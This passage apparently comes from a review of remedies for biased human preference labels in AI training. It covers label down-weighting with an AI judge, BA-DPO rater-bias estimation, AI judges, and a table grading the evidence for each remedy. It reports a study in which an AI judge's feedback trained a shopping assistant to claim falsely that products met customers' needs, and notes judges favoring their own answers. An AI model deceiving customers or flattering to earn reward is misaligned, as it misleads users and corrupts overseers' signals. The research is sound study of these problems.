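
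Horter and colleagues set β separately for each label. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a bias, and then:

β = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ sets where β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a label that is probably sound (D = 20%) gets a β of 0.95, and one that is probably biased (D = 80%) gets 0.05. If one label of the first kind favors A and three of the second kind favor B, ordinary training would score B about 1.1 higher. With these values of β, A scores about 2.5 higher.

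Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice questions about 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. They simulated biased raters by marking the biased answer as the preferred one three times out of four. A small language model trained in the ordinary way on these labels then gave the unbiased answer only 1.8% of the time. With adjusted weights, it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training. Fixed values of β between 0.1 and 1 did no better than ordinary training.

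The result depended on whether the AI judge could recognize the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, the method raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. For some biases the judge tended to flag the wrong answer as biased, so the researchers used 20 checked examples of each bias to correct it.

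No real rater produced these labels, and the questions had known answers. A missing warning or a slightly flattering tone may be harder to recognize than a textbook fallacy. The judge also determines whose labels count, so if its verdicts also favor flattery, the labels that reward flattery will get full weight. A useful test would be to train a model only on the judge's verdicts, to find out how much the human labels contribute.

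Horter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI risks being paternalistic when it decides that people didn't mean what they chose. This objection is strongest if raters hold authority of their own, in Coyne's sense, because the method then gives their votes less weight.

### Estimating each rater's bias

Another approach is to estimate the bias directly and subtract it. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, adapt direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model. The developer first declares an attribute that might bias raters, such as length. Each rater k then gets a number, θ_k (unrelated to Horter's threshold), for how strongly he or she favors answers with that attribute:

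P(rater k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + θ_k × (δ_A − δ_B))

Here δ is 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. When both answers have it or neither does, the last term disappears, leaving the ordinary formula. When a rater chooses an answer with the attribute over one without it, the model learns less about quality from the choice because the rater's bias partly explains it.

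The difficulty is that labels alone can't separate bias from quality. Suppose that B is flattering and A isn't, and that one rater prefers A 40% of the time and another does so 55% of the time. All three of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Explanation | True advantage of A over B | First rater's bias towards flattery | Second rater's bias towards flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, and both raters like flattery | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
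| The answers are equally good | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| B is better, and the second rater dislikes flattery | −0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |

In every row the first rater's bias is 0.6 higher than the second's, so we can learn from the labels how raters differ. But if we lower every rater's bias by some amount and raise the quality of every flattering answer by the same amount, the predicted choices don't change. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds in general. With a million more labels, we could measure the 40% and 55% more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which row is correct.

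Someone therefore has to set a standard. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the model before preference training, which also preserves any bias the model already had. The developer can instead set a target, such as having the attribute appear in half of the answers. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that judgments from a few people known to be unbiased could also provide the standard.

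The same problem arises with motivated blindness. If the declared attribute is "written by the sponsor's model", the developer can't tell from the labels whether raters favor the sponsor or the sponsor's model is better. Randomly varying who appears to pay, as suggested earlier, would measure how much the payer's name changes the labels, and the developer could subtract that amount.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real raters. For the simulation, they added signatures to chatbot answers and gave 60 artificial raters biases towards certain names. Ordinary training raised the share of signatures with a woman's name from about half to 96%. BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of such shifts. Its estimates of each rater's bias closely matched the assigned ones, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98.

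The real labels came from 227 people who had compared chatbot answers. Ordinary training made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average (a token is a word or part of one), and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Removing more might not have been better, since longer answers are sometimes more useful. Length is still a sensible attribute to watch, because even random labeling errors can favor longer answers. In Wu's experiment, reward models relied more on length as the share of randomly swapped labels rose.

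BA-DPO corrects only the biases that a developer thinks of, and only if a program can detect the attribute in the text. A program can easily count words, but somebody has to look up a citation to find out whether it was invented. The estimates of rater bias could help a developer find raters who need different instructions. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating these estimates as personal data. A developer that used them to dismiss people would also need to consider that they measure bias only relative to other raters.

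### Replacing raters with AI judges

Replacing human raters with an AI judge should remove the lapses that come from the raters' own interests, because the judge has no job to protect and doesn't get tired at the end of a shift. But the developer's interest remains, because the developer chooses the judge and writes its instructions. A team that rewrites those instructions until its model scores well can end up with a lenient judge without intending to.

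AI judges may also repeat human errors, since they learn from text that people wrote and often from preference labels. If raters rewarded flattery in the past, a judge trained on their labels may do the same. Horter and colleagues cite studies in which language models acquired cognitive biases both in their initial training on text and in later fine-tuning. Consistent with this, the two models they tested gave the unbiased answer only 42% and 46% of the time before any training on biased labels. Those models are small, and stronger ones do better at recognizing such biases. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a larger model that they used as a judge, identified the more biased answer 98% of the time on a separate set of 205 questions.

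The shopping experiment shows that a disinterested judge can still reward deception. Liang and colleagues' AI judge gained nothing from a sale, but its immediate feedback trained an assistant to claim falsely that products met the customer's requirements. The judge rewarded these claims because it didn't know the outcome, and replacing a human judge with an AI doesn't fix that.

Using one AI judge for everything also makes errors more uniform, because its verdicts will tend to repeat the same mistake, while different raters may overlook different things. The AI judges described earlier often favored their own answers and yielded to pressure. In Wu's tests, they were also more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their original preference was weak, so they seem least dependable on close calls, as people are.

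Bias is much easier to measure in AI judges than in people, though it may not be easier to remove. A developer can easily show an AI judge the same two answers in both orders, or under different company names, without the first showing affecting the second.

AI judges are probably most useful for checks that raters skip, such as opening every source and comparing it with the answer. These checks would address willful ignorance, which is likely to be common in rating work, without relying on AI to decide what is harmful or kind. People with no stake in the product could then recheck a sample of the AI judges' verdicts.

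### How thoroughly researchers have tested each remedy

The grades below describe who took part in the tests, so a remedy with a higher grade doesn't necessarily work better. "Only proposed" includes remedies that researchers have tested on simulated labels or AI models, but not on people.

| Remedy | Lapse it could reduce | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to do something specific | Deliberate shortcuts | Tested on other people | The best pledge raised reported income by 8.5 points |
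| General moral reminder | Ethical fading | Tested on other people | No reduction in cheating across 19 laboratories |
| Information about the model's limits | Misplaced trust in the model | Tested on raters of driving videos | Videos changed preferences, but the study didn't measure whether labels improved |
| Side-by-side judgment | Bias in judging a single answer | Tested on other people | 8% of employers took a below-average worker, against 51% |
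| Not knowing one's own position | Self-interested choice of rules | Tested on other people | More support for principles that put the worst-off first |
| Judging after the consequences | Harm that raters overlook or avoid | Tested on other people (chatbot users) | Ratings of a misleading assistant fell from 3.74 to 2.65 |
| Stating criteria before choosing | Reasons invented afterwards | Only proposed | None yet |
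| Less weight for doubtful labels | Biases that an AI judge can recognize | Only proposed | 67.6% unbiased answers with simulated labels, against 1.8% |
| Estimating raters' bias | Shared liking for a declared attribute | Tested on raters' labels | Removed about half of the added length |
| AI judges instead of raters | Lapses from raters' own interests | Only proposed | Removes raters' interests, but AI judges have biases of their own |
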